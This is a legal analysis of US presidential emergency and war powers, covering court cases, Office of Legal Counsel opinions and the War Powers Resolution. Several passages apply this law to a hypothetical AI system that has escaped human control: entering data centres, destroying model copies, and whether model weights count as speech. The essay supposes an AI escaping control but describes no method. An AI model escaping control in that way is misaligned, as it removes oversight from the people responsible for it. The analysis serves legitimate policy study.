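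Even a valid suspension of habeas corpus allows only detention. In 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan at home in Indiana, accused him of plotting to arm the Confederates, and had a military commission sentence him to death. In 1866 every Supreme Court Justice agreed that the trial was unlawful. Justice David Davis, writing for five of them, declared that the Constitution applies "equally in war and in peace". He said necessity could not justify setting it aside, because the Constitution already gives the government the powers it needs to survive. The army may try civilians only where war has actually closed the courts. Indiana's courts were open, and the threat of invasion was not enough to justify a military trial there.

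Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for the other four, thought Congress could have authorised such trials. He argued that courts might be open and still be "wholly incompetent to avert threatened danger". But he agreed that the President could not set up military courts without Congress, except in a case of "controlling necessity". Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Ex Parte Milligan*, note that the result caused little controversy because the war was over and few people still wanted to punish Northern opponents of it. The Court had avoided such questions during the fighting, so *Milligan* is better evidence of what the law is than of what judges will do in a crisis.

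Davis's language is also too absolute to describe all the cases. In *The Commander-in-Chief and the Necessities of War*, Dehn (2011) finds that the Supreme Court has accepted a doctrine of public necessity, which lets the President override private rights, and even some constitutional ones, in an armed conflict if the need is urgent enough. The rule in *Caltex* fits this description. Dehn distinguishes this doctrine from "governmental necessity", the much broader claim that the President may do anything necessary to counter an imminent threat to the nation's existence. He finds that courts have never clearly addressed this broader claim, which is also the one a President would be most tempted to make about an AI system that had escaped human control.

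*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the best-known case in which the Court accepted a claim of military necessity that it should have rejected. In February 1942 Roosevelt let military commanders exclude people from parts of the country, and Congress soon made it a crime to disobey them. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. A court convicted Fred Korematsu for staying in his home town in California, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Black, who later wrote the steel seizure opinion, said that courts must be very suspicious of racial restrictions, but he accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. Because Congress had backed the order, the President's power was at its strongest, and only an individual right could have stopped him. Justice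 Jackson warned in dissent that the decision would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for anyone who could claim an urgent need.

In 1984 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence that undermined the army's claims. The Supreme Court repudiated its *Korematsu* decision in 2018, when Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Hawaii* that it was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". In the same case the Court upheld President Trump's ban on travellers from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Roberts said that moving citizens into camps because of their race had nothing to do with controlling which foreigners enter. Justice Sotomayor replied that the majority was repeating the mistake by accepting a weak claim of national security. No President could now rely on *Korematsu*, but the Court has not said how closely judges should examine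 such claims.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court required more than a short statement by a Defense Department official to justify detaining a citizen. Yaser Hamdi, an American captured in Afghanistan, had been held in naval prisons without charge on the basis of such a statement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four Justices, found that Congress had authorised the detention of enemy fighters when it approved the war. But she concluded that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled Hamdi to know the reasons for his detention and dispute them before a neutral decision-maker. She would let the government use hearsay and require Hamdi to rebut its evidence. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Stevens, argued that the government had to prosecute a citizen for treason or some other crime unless Congress suspended habeas corpus. Only Justice Thomas accepted the government's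 whole position.

### Searches and publication

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government normally needs a warrant from a judge. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith case after the trial judge, the Nixon administration had tapped a telephone without a warrant while investigating domestic radicals, one of whom was accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The government argued that judges could not understand security intelligence and might leak it. All eight Justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell answered that judges regularly deal with difficult and secret matters, and that officials investigating a threat should not alone decide whether a search is justified. He left open whether surveillance of foreign powers and their agents requires a warrant, and said that Congress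 could design a different kind of warrant for security cases.

The Keith case concerned continuing surveillance, where officials had time to ask a judge. In a sudden emergency, they may not need a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause of the fire. If investigators come back later, they generally need the owner's consent or a warrant.

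The First Amendment protects speech most strongly against a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance. In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers. The government asked the courts to stop them, citing the President's responsibility for foreign affairs and defence. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, in *New York Times v. United States*, holding that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

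The Justices in the majority disagreed about what would justify an injunction against publication. Black and Douglas would never have allowed one against the news. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, was convinced that some of the documents would do harm but could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would do something like endanger a troopship already at sea. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions, and Marshall noted that it had refused to. The newspapers therefore won partly on the right to publish and partly, like the steel companies, because Congress had not authorised what the President wanted to do.

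### Entering a data centre and destroying a copy

No court has recognised constitutional rights for an AI system, but the companies that own the model, the servers and the building have them, and so do their customers. If a model were causing serious harm from a data centre, the operator would probably let federal agents in, and its consent would remove the need for a warrant. If the operator refused, the government's best precedent would be *Michigan v. Tyler*. Agents could enter without a warrant to stop an attack in progress, as firefighters can to put out a fire. Federal judges can approve warrants by telephone, so the government would have to explain why it could not wait even for that. Once the danger was under control, searching the company's records or watching its network for weeks would be much closer to the surveillance in the Keith case, for which the Supreme Court required a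 warrant.

Government lawyers might also cite *Luther v. Borden* (1849), in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officers acting under a state's martial law could break into a house to arrest suspected rebels if they used no more force than necessary. But in that case, Rhode Island's legislature had declared martial law during an armed rebellion. After *Milligan*, the President could hardly impose martial law on a Virginia district with open courts just because one building there held a dangerous computer.

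If agents deleted a copy of the model and the owner sought compensation, the *Caltex* rule would favour the government. A model that is spreading or attacking other systems is more like a fire than an oil depot, because the property itself is the danger. Vinson cited a 1909 case in which American soldiers in Cuba destroyed a factory because they thought it harboured a contagious disease, and the owners got nothing. Even Douglas distinguished the depots from a public nuisance, so he might have denied payment for a model that was doing harm. The owner would have a stronger claim if agents destroyed a harmless copy stored on a disk as a precaution, or if they could have disconnected the machine instead. The amount at stake would depend on whether other copies survived.

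If the government instead kept the copy and ran it, perhaps to study the attack or defend its own networks, it would be using the property, as it used the steamboats, and would owe compensation. If it only told the company to switch the model off, it could cite the gold mine case and argue that it owed nothing. But paying compensation would not give the President a power he lacked.

### Are model weights speech?

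An order forbidding a company to publish model weights raises a First Amendment issue only if publishing them counts as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it does, and lawyers argue mainly from cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. The lower courts agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that programmers read and write, can be protected speech. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

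Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students. Nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one, and the weights control what a machine does without conveying an idea to anyone. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, and read the Bernstein case as denying object code protection. That overstates the decision, which concerned source code and left object code undecided. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion. The comparison to object code is still a good one. Mark and Scher have a stake in the answer, since they want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models.

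Their opponents can reply that a language model's function is expressive, so a court can't separate the machine from what it expresses. Researchers also publish weights for others to study, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. The best answer is probably that this justifies protecting publication for research but doesn't make every file of numbers speech.

Even if a model's weights are partly speech, the government may be able to restrict what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs had expressive elements but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on releasing weights that could run a cyberattack might survive for the same reason. A ban on a paper explaining how the model worked would be much harder to defend, and Mark and Scher think the government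 would have to meet the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case.

A model's output has a stronger claim to protection as speech than its weights do. Mark and Scher argue that a person who uses a model to produce text is speaking through a tool, even if the result isn't quite what the person intended. Readers also have rights, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. But Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model itself as a speaker. If a model were sending out messages or malicious code that no person had asked for, the company would struggle to argue that an order to stop it restricted anyone's speech. Customers using the same model for ordinary writing might still object to a complete shutdown.

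If a court did apply the Pentagon Papers test to weights, the government could easily show that the damage would be irreparable, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It would have more trouble showing that the damage would be direct and immediate, because somebody would still have to obtain enough computing power and use the model to do harm. The government would also need legal authority for an injunction. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but he relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allowed injunctions. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar information.

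## How has the executive branch widened the claim since 1945?

In 1787 Madison and Gerry wanted to leave the President the power to repel sudden attacks. Since 1945 the executive branch has claimed much more. Its lawyers now say that the President may use force abroad whenever he reasonably finds that it serves an important national interest, as long as the operation is too limited to be a "war" in the constitutional sense. They developed this view mostly in their own legal opinions, which courts have rarely tested.

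### Korea, Iran and the attacks of 2001

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Within a week President Truman had committed American aircraft, ships and ground troops, and he never asked Congress to authorise the war. The State Department defended him in a memorandum called *Authority of the President to Repel the Attack in Korea*. The title echoed Madison's phrase, but the attack was on South Korea, not the United States, so the department relied on a list of 85 occasions when Presidents had used force without Congress, and on the importance of keeping the new United Nations effective.

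Fisher thinks this was the decisive break with the Constitution. Most of the 85 episodes were small, such as landings to protect Americans or pursue pirates, and were poor precedents for the Korean War, which killed more than 36,000 American service members. He also argues that the UN's approval could not substitute for that of Congress. A 1945 law required Congress to approve any agreement placing American forces at the Security Council's disposal, and Truman had no such agreement.

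OLC turned the list of past episodes into a legal argument in February 1980, while Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage. It reasoned that Presidents of both parties had sent forces abroad without Congress's approval for so long that the practice was evidence of a broad constitutional power. This is the idea of a "gloss" that Frankfurter described in the steel case. But OLC also accepted that Congress could limit such operations to 60 days.

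John Yoo, then a deputy at OLC, recognised no such limit in his opinion of 25 September 2001. A week earlier Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September. Yoo advised that the President could also strike terrorist groups and states that had nothing to do with those attacks. He added that no statute could restrict the President's decisions about how, when or how forcefully to respond to terrorism, which were "for the President alone to make". A month later Yoo and a colleague advised that the military could act against terrorists inside the United States and that the Fourth Amendment would not apply to those operations. In 2008 OLC warned officials not to treat the second opinion as authoritative.

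### The two-part test

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) set out the modern test in full in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011). In March 2011 Muammar Qadhafi's troops were preparing to retake the rebel city of Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and President Obama ordered air strikes without approval from Congress. Libya had not attacked the United States, but OLC wrote that repelling an attack is "by no means the only basis" on which a President may act alone.

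OLC asked whether the operation would serve a sufficiently important national interest, and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war requiring Congress's approval. It found two such interests, stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the Security Council. It then reasoned that "war" generally covers only prolonged and substantial fighting, usually with serious risk to American troops over a long period. OLC had already relied on that view to approve plans to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and about the same number to Bosnia in 1995.

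The national interest part of the test excludes very little, since a President can always cite some interest. The other part depends on predicting how large and long the fighting will be. A Federalist Society article summed up OLC's advice on Libya as a forecast of "a small, short war", but NATO's campaign there lasted seven months.

In one respect, though, OLC claimed less in 2011 than Yoo had in 2001. It described the President's independent authority as existing "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it". The opinion therefore supports a President acting when Congress has been silent, but leaves open whether the President may act against a specific restriction.

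### From Syria to Venezuela

OLC applied the test fairly easily to the strikes on Syria in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France hit three sites linked to chemical weapons in a single night. It cited regional stability, the humanitarian disaster and the need to deter the use of chemical weapons. There was no Security Council resolution to support this time, so OLC could not rely on one of the two interests it had cited for Libya. It gave weight to the military's plans to limit casualties and avoid a clash with Russia.

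The test mainly covers the operation that the President expects to carry out, but even a brief strike can start a long war. The American drone strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, in Baghdad in January 2020 exposed this flaw. OLC relied on Article II and the 2002 law authorising the Iraq war, and it treated the strike as a limited operation. Five days later, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American troops suffered brain injuries. Neither side went further, but that was partly Iran's choice.

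President Trump has gone much further since September 2025, when American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that he said were carrying drugs. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* reports that OLC wrote its opinion on 5 September, three days after an attack in which a second strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The opinion is secret, but members of Congress who have read it say it treats the United States as being in an armed conflict with drug smugglers. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters on sight, whereas police must normally try to arrest smugglers.

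The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, is suing to have the opinion published. The judge found strong evidence that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy" and ordered the government to show it to him privately. He was deciding whether the public may read the opinion, so his ruling does not settle whether the strikes are lawful.

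The administration did publish a redacted version of its opinion on Venezuela. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges. OLC had approved the plan on 23 December. According to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), OLC's lawyers assumed as many as 200 armed guards might be protecting him in "a literal fort", and argued that such resistance justified sending soldiers to protect the officers making the arrest.

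This resembles the protective power, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve* similarly defends the raid as military help for officers serving an arrest warrant. But Neagle was guarding a judge travelling to his own court. In Caracas, the government created the danger by flying its officers into another country, then used that danger to justify force. OLC admitted that it could find no established test for when Article II alone allows the military to support law enforcement abroad.

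OLC also had trouble fitting the raid into its own precedents. It had approved the Haiti operation partly because no bombardment would precede the landing, and the Libya operation partly because no ground invasion would follow the bombing. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* notes that the Venezuela plan included both. OLC expected up to 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route, but doubted that even losing the entire strike force would bring casualties on the scale of a war in the constitutional sense, citing the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam as a comparison.

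OLC called the risk of a wider war the hardest part of its analysis, and resolved it by relying on assurances that the government had no contingency plan for a sustained campaign or an occupation. In 2018 OLC had treated careful planning to prevent escalation as a point in the President's favour, but in 2025 it treated the lack of a contingency plan the same way, which gives future administrations a reason not to make one. Even then, OLC wrote only that the President "likely could conclude" that the raid would fall short of war. Just Security consistently opposes these operations, but it relies here on OLC's own words.

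KEYT reported that OLC drew heavily on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, who led the office at the time. Senator Dick Durbin has asked the Justice Department to rescind it because Barr concluded that the President could "override" the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

The 2026 war with Iran was much larger. American and Israeli forces began bombing on 28 February and killed the country's leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior figures in the first attacks. Iran retaliated, and the two sides fought until a ceasefire on 7 April. It is hard to see how more than five weeks of fighting with a large state could pass a test based on nature, scope and duration. A government lawyer could reply that the bombing put few American troops at risk on the ground, but if that were enough to pass, the test would exclude little. In June 2026 senators were still asking the administration to publish any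 OLC opinion that justified the war, according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026).

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of fighting in Vietnam. Section 2(c) recognises only three situations in which the President may send forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific authorisation by statute, or "a national emergency created by attack" on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. This is close to what Madison and Gerry intended. It leaves out rescuing Americans abroad and nearly everything that OLC now calls a national interest.

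Executive branch lawyers treat section 2(c) as a statement of policy with no binding force. The statute is oddly drafted, and their reading is defensible. They note that Congress's committee report said the law's later sections did not depend on section 2(c), and that the law says it is not intended to change the President's constitutional authority.

The binding provisions require the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must then stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the deadline. He may take up to 30 more days if he needs the time to withdraw the troops safely.

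OLC argues that this timetable "makes sense only if" the President may start hostilities without Congress. But Congress also needed a timetable for cases where the United States is attacked and the President has to respond before seeking authorisation. The timetable therefore doesn't show that Congress accepted a wider power. The law also says that nothing in it gives the President authority he would not otherwise have.

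Presidents have seldom declared the 60-day limit void. They have usually argued that it did not apply:

- In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. OLC later concluded that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it, although the Resolution says that funding alone does not count unless Congress specifically says so.
- In 2011 the Obama administration claimed that the Libyan operation no longer involved "hostilities", because the Americans faced little danger and had no troops on the ground.
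- President Biden's administration described its strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, as defensive. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* recounts a speaker's argument that this theory goes back to OLC's 1980 opinion but fits neither the law nor the facts.
- The Trump administration claimed that the boat strikes fell outside the Resolution because the crews could not endanger the Americans attacking them. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked the result, in which the case for killing people gets stronger as they become less of a threat.

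During the Iran war, the administration offered a new reading of the 60-day limit. Trump had reported the war to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock. The next day, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April. If a ceasefire only pauses the clock, renewed bombing would use up the remaining days, but if the hostilities have ended, the President could claim another 60 days. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported that the administration planned to reset the clock if fighting resumed.

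The facts fit neither version very well. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reported that the navy was still blockading Iranian ports and more than 50,000 American service members remained in the region. Hegseth had said they could resume attacks "at the push of a button". JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) argues that forces in that position are at least facing imminent hostilities, which the Resolution also covers.

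*Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, from the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, criticizes the administration less harshly. It notes that the administration neither defied the Resolution as unconstitutional nor used the 30-day extension. The Resolution doesn't define "hostilities", and a genuine end to a war must somehow stop the Resolution's clock. But the critics have the better argument while a blockade continues, since a blockade is an act of war.

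Both houses then voted to end the war, the House by 215 to 208 and the Senate by 50 to 48, with four Republicans in each joining the Democrats. They used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. The 1973 law said that such a resolution could force him to withdraw troops, but the reasoning of *INS v. Chadha* makes that provision very doubtful, and The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) describes the Senate's vote as lacking the force of law. Trump could have vetoed a binding resolution, so Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in each house to stop him, even though it wrote the 1973 law to make Presidents seek its permission.

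### How imminent must a threat be?

Imminence is the requirement that a threat be so close that waiting for Congress or a court would leave too little time for an effective response. Lawyers took the word mainly from international law, where it limits when a country may strike first.

In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night, burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been carrying supplies to Canadian rebels, and killed an American. Secretary of State Daniel Webster responded with the classic statement of the limits on self-defence, demanding that Britain show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard but insisted that the raid had met it.

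Webster was writing about relations between countries, and he did not claim that a President who met his standard could act without Congress. His standard is still a useful measure of how urgent a threat must be if urgency is the reason for bypassing Congress, because Congress would have no time to vote on a threat that leaves no time to think.

The George W. Bush administration thought this standard left too little room to act against terrorists and hidden weapons. In its 2002 opinion on Iraq, OLC weighed the timing of an attack alongside its probability, the harm it could do, and whether the government might lose its best chance to prevent it. Under this approach, a very destructive threat can count as imminent even if it is far from certain and some way off.

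The Justice Department loosened the requirement again in a November 2011 white paper on killing American citizens who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda abroad. It wrote that the government did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" would happen in the immediate future. It reasoned that such leaders were always planning attacks, that officials might not learn of every plot, and that they might get only one opportunity to strike. A leader's continuing role could therefore make him an imminent threat even if he was doing nothing at the time and the government did not know when or where an attack would occur.

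This makes some sense, because a government that waits to learn the date of an attack may act too late. But it changes the meaning of "imminent". Under Webster's standard the attack itself had to be close, while under the white paper it could be enough that the chance to prevent it was about to pass. Congress had also authorised force against al-Qaeda, so the white paper does not show that a loosely defined imminent threat gives the President inherent authority.

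The administration's arguments about Iran in 2026 went further. In April, according to The Jerusalem Post, State Department legal adviser Reed Rubinstein argued that the United States was defending itself and Israel and that the bombing continued an existing conflict. If a conflict is already under way, the government does not have to show that a new attack is imminent. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* notes that he published this explanation almost two months after the war began.

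### Orders drafted in advance

Presidents have also prepared for emergencies in secret. Presidential emergency action documents are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a President could sign immediately in a catastrophe. Officials began writing them under President Eisenhower as part of planning for a Soviet nuclear attack. The government has never published one, and there is no public record of a President using one.

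Outsiders know about these drafts mostly from references in other government files, many of them collected by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Those files indicate that Cold War drafts covered martial law, detention of people officials considered dangerous, suspension of habeas corpus and censorship of the press. Records from George W. Bush's presidential library suggest that at least one later draft dealt with emergency powers over communications networks under the Communications Act of 1934.

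A draft order creates no power by itself, so each document would still need authority from a statute or Article II. Several of the Cold War drafts would be very hard to defend under *Milligan*. Because the documents are secret, neither Congress nor a court can examine their legal claims until a President has acted.

### Can practice settle the question?

Defenders of the executive's position rely on the Constitution's text as well as practice. Yoo argues that declaring war means defining the legal relations between countries, and that the Declare War Clause does not give Congress control over every decision to fight. WTAR's *Operation Epic Fury and War Powers* quotes him in support of the Iran strikes. Yoo says Congress restrains the President by refusing him money or impeaching him. He has a point that Congress raises and funds the forces, and has often paid for operations it did not authorise.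 But refusing money works slowly when the President already has a standing army and a large stock of missiles.

In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, a two-part 2008 study, David Barron and Martin Lederman asked a different question, whether Congress may restrict a military operation by statute. They found that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the founding, and that Presidents had rarely claimed a right to ignore such laws before the mid-twentieth century. They accept that Congress cannot take command of the forces away from the President, but think it still has wide authority over how he uses them. Their history is a strong answer to Yoo's 2001 opinion. Both men later worked at OLC, where Barron signed an opinion approving the killing of an American citizen in Yemen, so they did not oppose broad executive power in every form.

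Long practice carries some legal weight, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Dames & Moore*, but it supports brief strikes and rescues much better than weeks of bombing. The written record of that practice is also one-sided. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* points out that the White House chooses what to ask OLC and which facts to supply. OLC also usually writes down its approvals but not its refusals. Goldsmith (2025), who once ran OLC, thought in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional* that OLC's precedents could justify the smaller American attack on Iran in June 2025. But he also thinks they no longer meaningfully limit air and missile strikes, because each opinion extends the claim further.

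A President could apply the same test to a dangerous AI system running on servers abroad, but the opinions offer much less support for using force against a company at home. Even abroad, judges have usually dismissed lawsuits over the use of force without deciding who was right. The blockade of Iran might produce a different kind of case, and Brookings reports a suggestion that it could, at least in theory, involve the courts. A shipowner whose vessel the navy captured would have lost property, as the owners in the *Prize Cases* had, and a judge would find that claim harder to dismiss than a complaint from a member of Congress.

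## Who decides that an emergency is real?

The President decides at first, because somebody has to act before anyone can check the facts. Courts can sometimes review his finding afterwards, but they have never settled how closely. They have deferred most when the President called out troops under a statute, and least when officials used an emergency to override the property rights of people who were breaking no law.

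Congress once gave judges a part in the decision. Under the militia act of 1792, the President could call out the militia to enforce federal law only after a federal judge had notified him that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. George Washington obtained this notice from Justice James Wilson in 1794, before he sent troops against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the requirement in a new act the next year, and the leading case on deference to the President arose under that act.

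### A militiaman's fine

Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, failed to report for duty in 1814, when President Madison was calling up troops to fight the British. A court martial fined him $96, more than three years after the war had ended. A deputy marshal named Martin took some of his goods to cover the fine, and Mott sued to get them back. One of his nineteen objections was that nobody had alleged that the President had determined there was an invasion or a danger of one.

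The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Mott in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Joseph Story, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the authority to decide whether the emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President", and that his decision was conclusive for everyone else. Story's reasons were mostly practical. An enemy might succeed while soldiers stopped to weigh the evidence. If a private could dispute the danger, so could every officer. Anyone who obeyed would also risk a lawsuit in which a jury decided whether the President had been right. The President's evidence might also fall short of legal proof or contain secrets. Story accepted that a President could abuse this power, but thought elections and a watchful Congress were the remedy.

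Story also relied on the wording of the act, but this argument is weaker. The act let the President call up as many men "as he may judge necessary" to repel an invasion. That wording lets him decide how many men to call, but it doesn't expressly make him the only judge of whether there is an invasion. Story was also interpreting a power that Congress had given the President, so his opinion is much weaker support for a President who has no statute and wants to be the only judge of the facts that give him power.

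### The Texas oil wells

In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared that several oil-producing counties were in a state of insurrection and sent the National Guard to shut the wells. He said reckless pumping was wasting oil and local people were angry enough to take the law into their own hands. The wells reopened in September under limits set by the state's Railroad Commission. Some owners sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the commission from limiting their wells to less than 5,000 barrels a day. The governor then had his general impose the same 165-barrel limit the judge had just blocked, and later cut it to 100.

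The trial court examined the evidence for an emergency and found very little. There had been no riot, the courts were open, and the troops had never had to put down a mob. The governor and his general testified that they had heard reports of plans to dynamite the wells, but they offered no evidence that anyone had used dynamite or threatened any particular property.

In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the governor. Chief Justice Hughes accepted *Martin* and wrote that an executive's decision to call out troops is conclusive. He also wrote that the executive has "a permitted range of honest judgment" about how to restore order. But he held that the limits of military discretion, and whether an official has overstepped them, "are judicial questions", because otherwise a governor could escape the Constitution just by asserting necessity. The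 state suggested that the owners might have to wait until the emergency ended to hold the governor accountable, but Hughes answered that a court could stop him immediately if they had no other adequate remedy.

*Martin* and *Sterling* are easier to reconcile than their language suggests, because they concerned different decisions. In *Martin*, Story protected the President's decision to summon soldiers against a challenge by Mott, one of the soldiers. In *Sterling*, Hughes reviewed what a governor did to oil owners' property after the soldiers arrived. An AI company ordered to shut down a model would be in much the same position as the oil owners, since it would be running a lawful business that an official considered too dangerous to continue. Federal judges do supervise governors more readily than they supervise Presidents, as a government lawyer would point out, but the steel seizure case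 shows that they will also stop a President's order to a private business.

### Los Angeles and Portland

The Trump administration argued in 2025 that judges could not review its use of the National Guard at all. In June the President called up 4,000 California Guard members under section 12406, the statute he later used in Illinois. Five days after the first call-up, Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco ruled that the President had not met the statute's requirement that he be "unable" to execute federal law. Breyer read "unable" strictly, so it was not enough that protesters had made law enforcement harder or riskier.

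A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the district judge's order. They held that courts could review the President's decision, because his power came from a statute with conditions and judges regularly decide whether officials have met such conditions. They wrote that they might have reviewed his findings in the ordinary way if they had only the statute's text. But *Martin* had interpreted a predecessor of this statute, and Congress had rewritten the law several times without rejecting Story's reading. They therefore asked only whether the President had made "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'". "Colorable" means having some plausible basis.

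Under this test, a court could still reject a decision that was absurd, made in bad faith or based on no evidence. The government had evidence that protesters had thrown lumps of concrete at federal officers and rammed a federal building's garage with large rubbish containers, and the judges thought that was enough. The Ninth Circuit took the phrase "range of honest judgment" from *Sterling*, where Hughes had used it about the measures an executive takes to restore order, and applied it to the earlier question of whether he may call up troops at all. California therefore got more review than Story would have allowed, but much less than the Texas oil owners had received.

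Judges reached different conclusions when they applied the test in Portland, Oregon. Judge Karin Immergut found in October that the President's description of the city was "simply untethered to the facts", because the protests outside an immigration building there had been small for weeks. On 20 October a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025) found the evidence sufficient to call up 200 Oregon Guard members. The panel and Immergut differed mainly on how far back to look, since the panel thought the President could also count violence from earlier in the summer. The full court soon set the panel's decision aside to rehear the case.

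In December, Breyer considered whether the President could keep the California troops in service months after the June protests. In *Newsom v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he accepted that the appeals court's test bound him but again ruled against the government, which had argued that once the first call-up was valid, no court could review later extensions. Under that argument, a week of unrest could support a deployment of any length.

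Judges can often avoid deciding whether an emergency is real. The steel companies won without disputing Truman's evidence about the war, and *Trump v. Illinois* depended on the meaning of "regular forces". A challenger who can make a purely legal argument of this kind will usually prefer it, because a judge can accept it without contradicting the President about a threat to the country.

### What keeps a case out of court

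A plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal injury that a court can remedy. Tom Campbell, a Republican congressman, and 30 colleagues lacked standing when they sued over President Clinton's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The House had rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2 and tied, 213 to 213, on authorising the air strikes. But it had voted 290 to 139 against requiring Clinton to withdraw, and Congress had funded the campaign.

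The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed their suit in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000). Judge Laurence Silberman wrote for the court that Congress could have forbidden the bombing, cut off the money or impeached the President. The plaintiffs had been outvoted, and they could not go to court to reverse that result. Judge Randolph would also have dismissed the case as moot because the bombing had ended eight months before the ruling, leaving nothing to decide.

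Courts also refuse to decide political questions, which are those that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that judges have no workable legal standard for deciding. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, Judge Silberman argued in a separate opinion that no one could bring Campbell's claims. He reasoned that the President may respond to a war that someone else has started, so a court would have to decide who started it, perhaps without access to secret information. Judge Tatel replied that courts could decide whether the President had exceeded his authority if someone with standing sued.

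Even an owner with an obvious injury can lose on this ground. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued for compensation, but in 2010 the full D.C. Circuit threw out their case because deciding it would have required judging whether the strike was justified.

The Supreme Court has since become less willing to let judges avoid such disputes. In 2012 it held that courts could decide whether the Jerusalem passport law was valid, even though the case involved delicate foreign policy, and Ramsey (2018) reads that decision as a major shift. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Newsom*, reasoning that the political question doctrine doesn't apply when the dispute is about the limits of a statute. If federal agents seized an American company's servers, the company would therefore probably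 get a hearing. If a U.S. strike abroad destroyed a foreign company's servers, the company's position would be much closer to that of the Sudanese factory's owners, whose case was dismissed.

Secrecy would still be a problem for the American company. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judges can read some secret material in private, but a company can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see.

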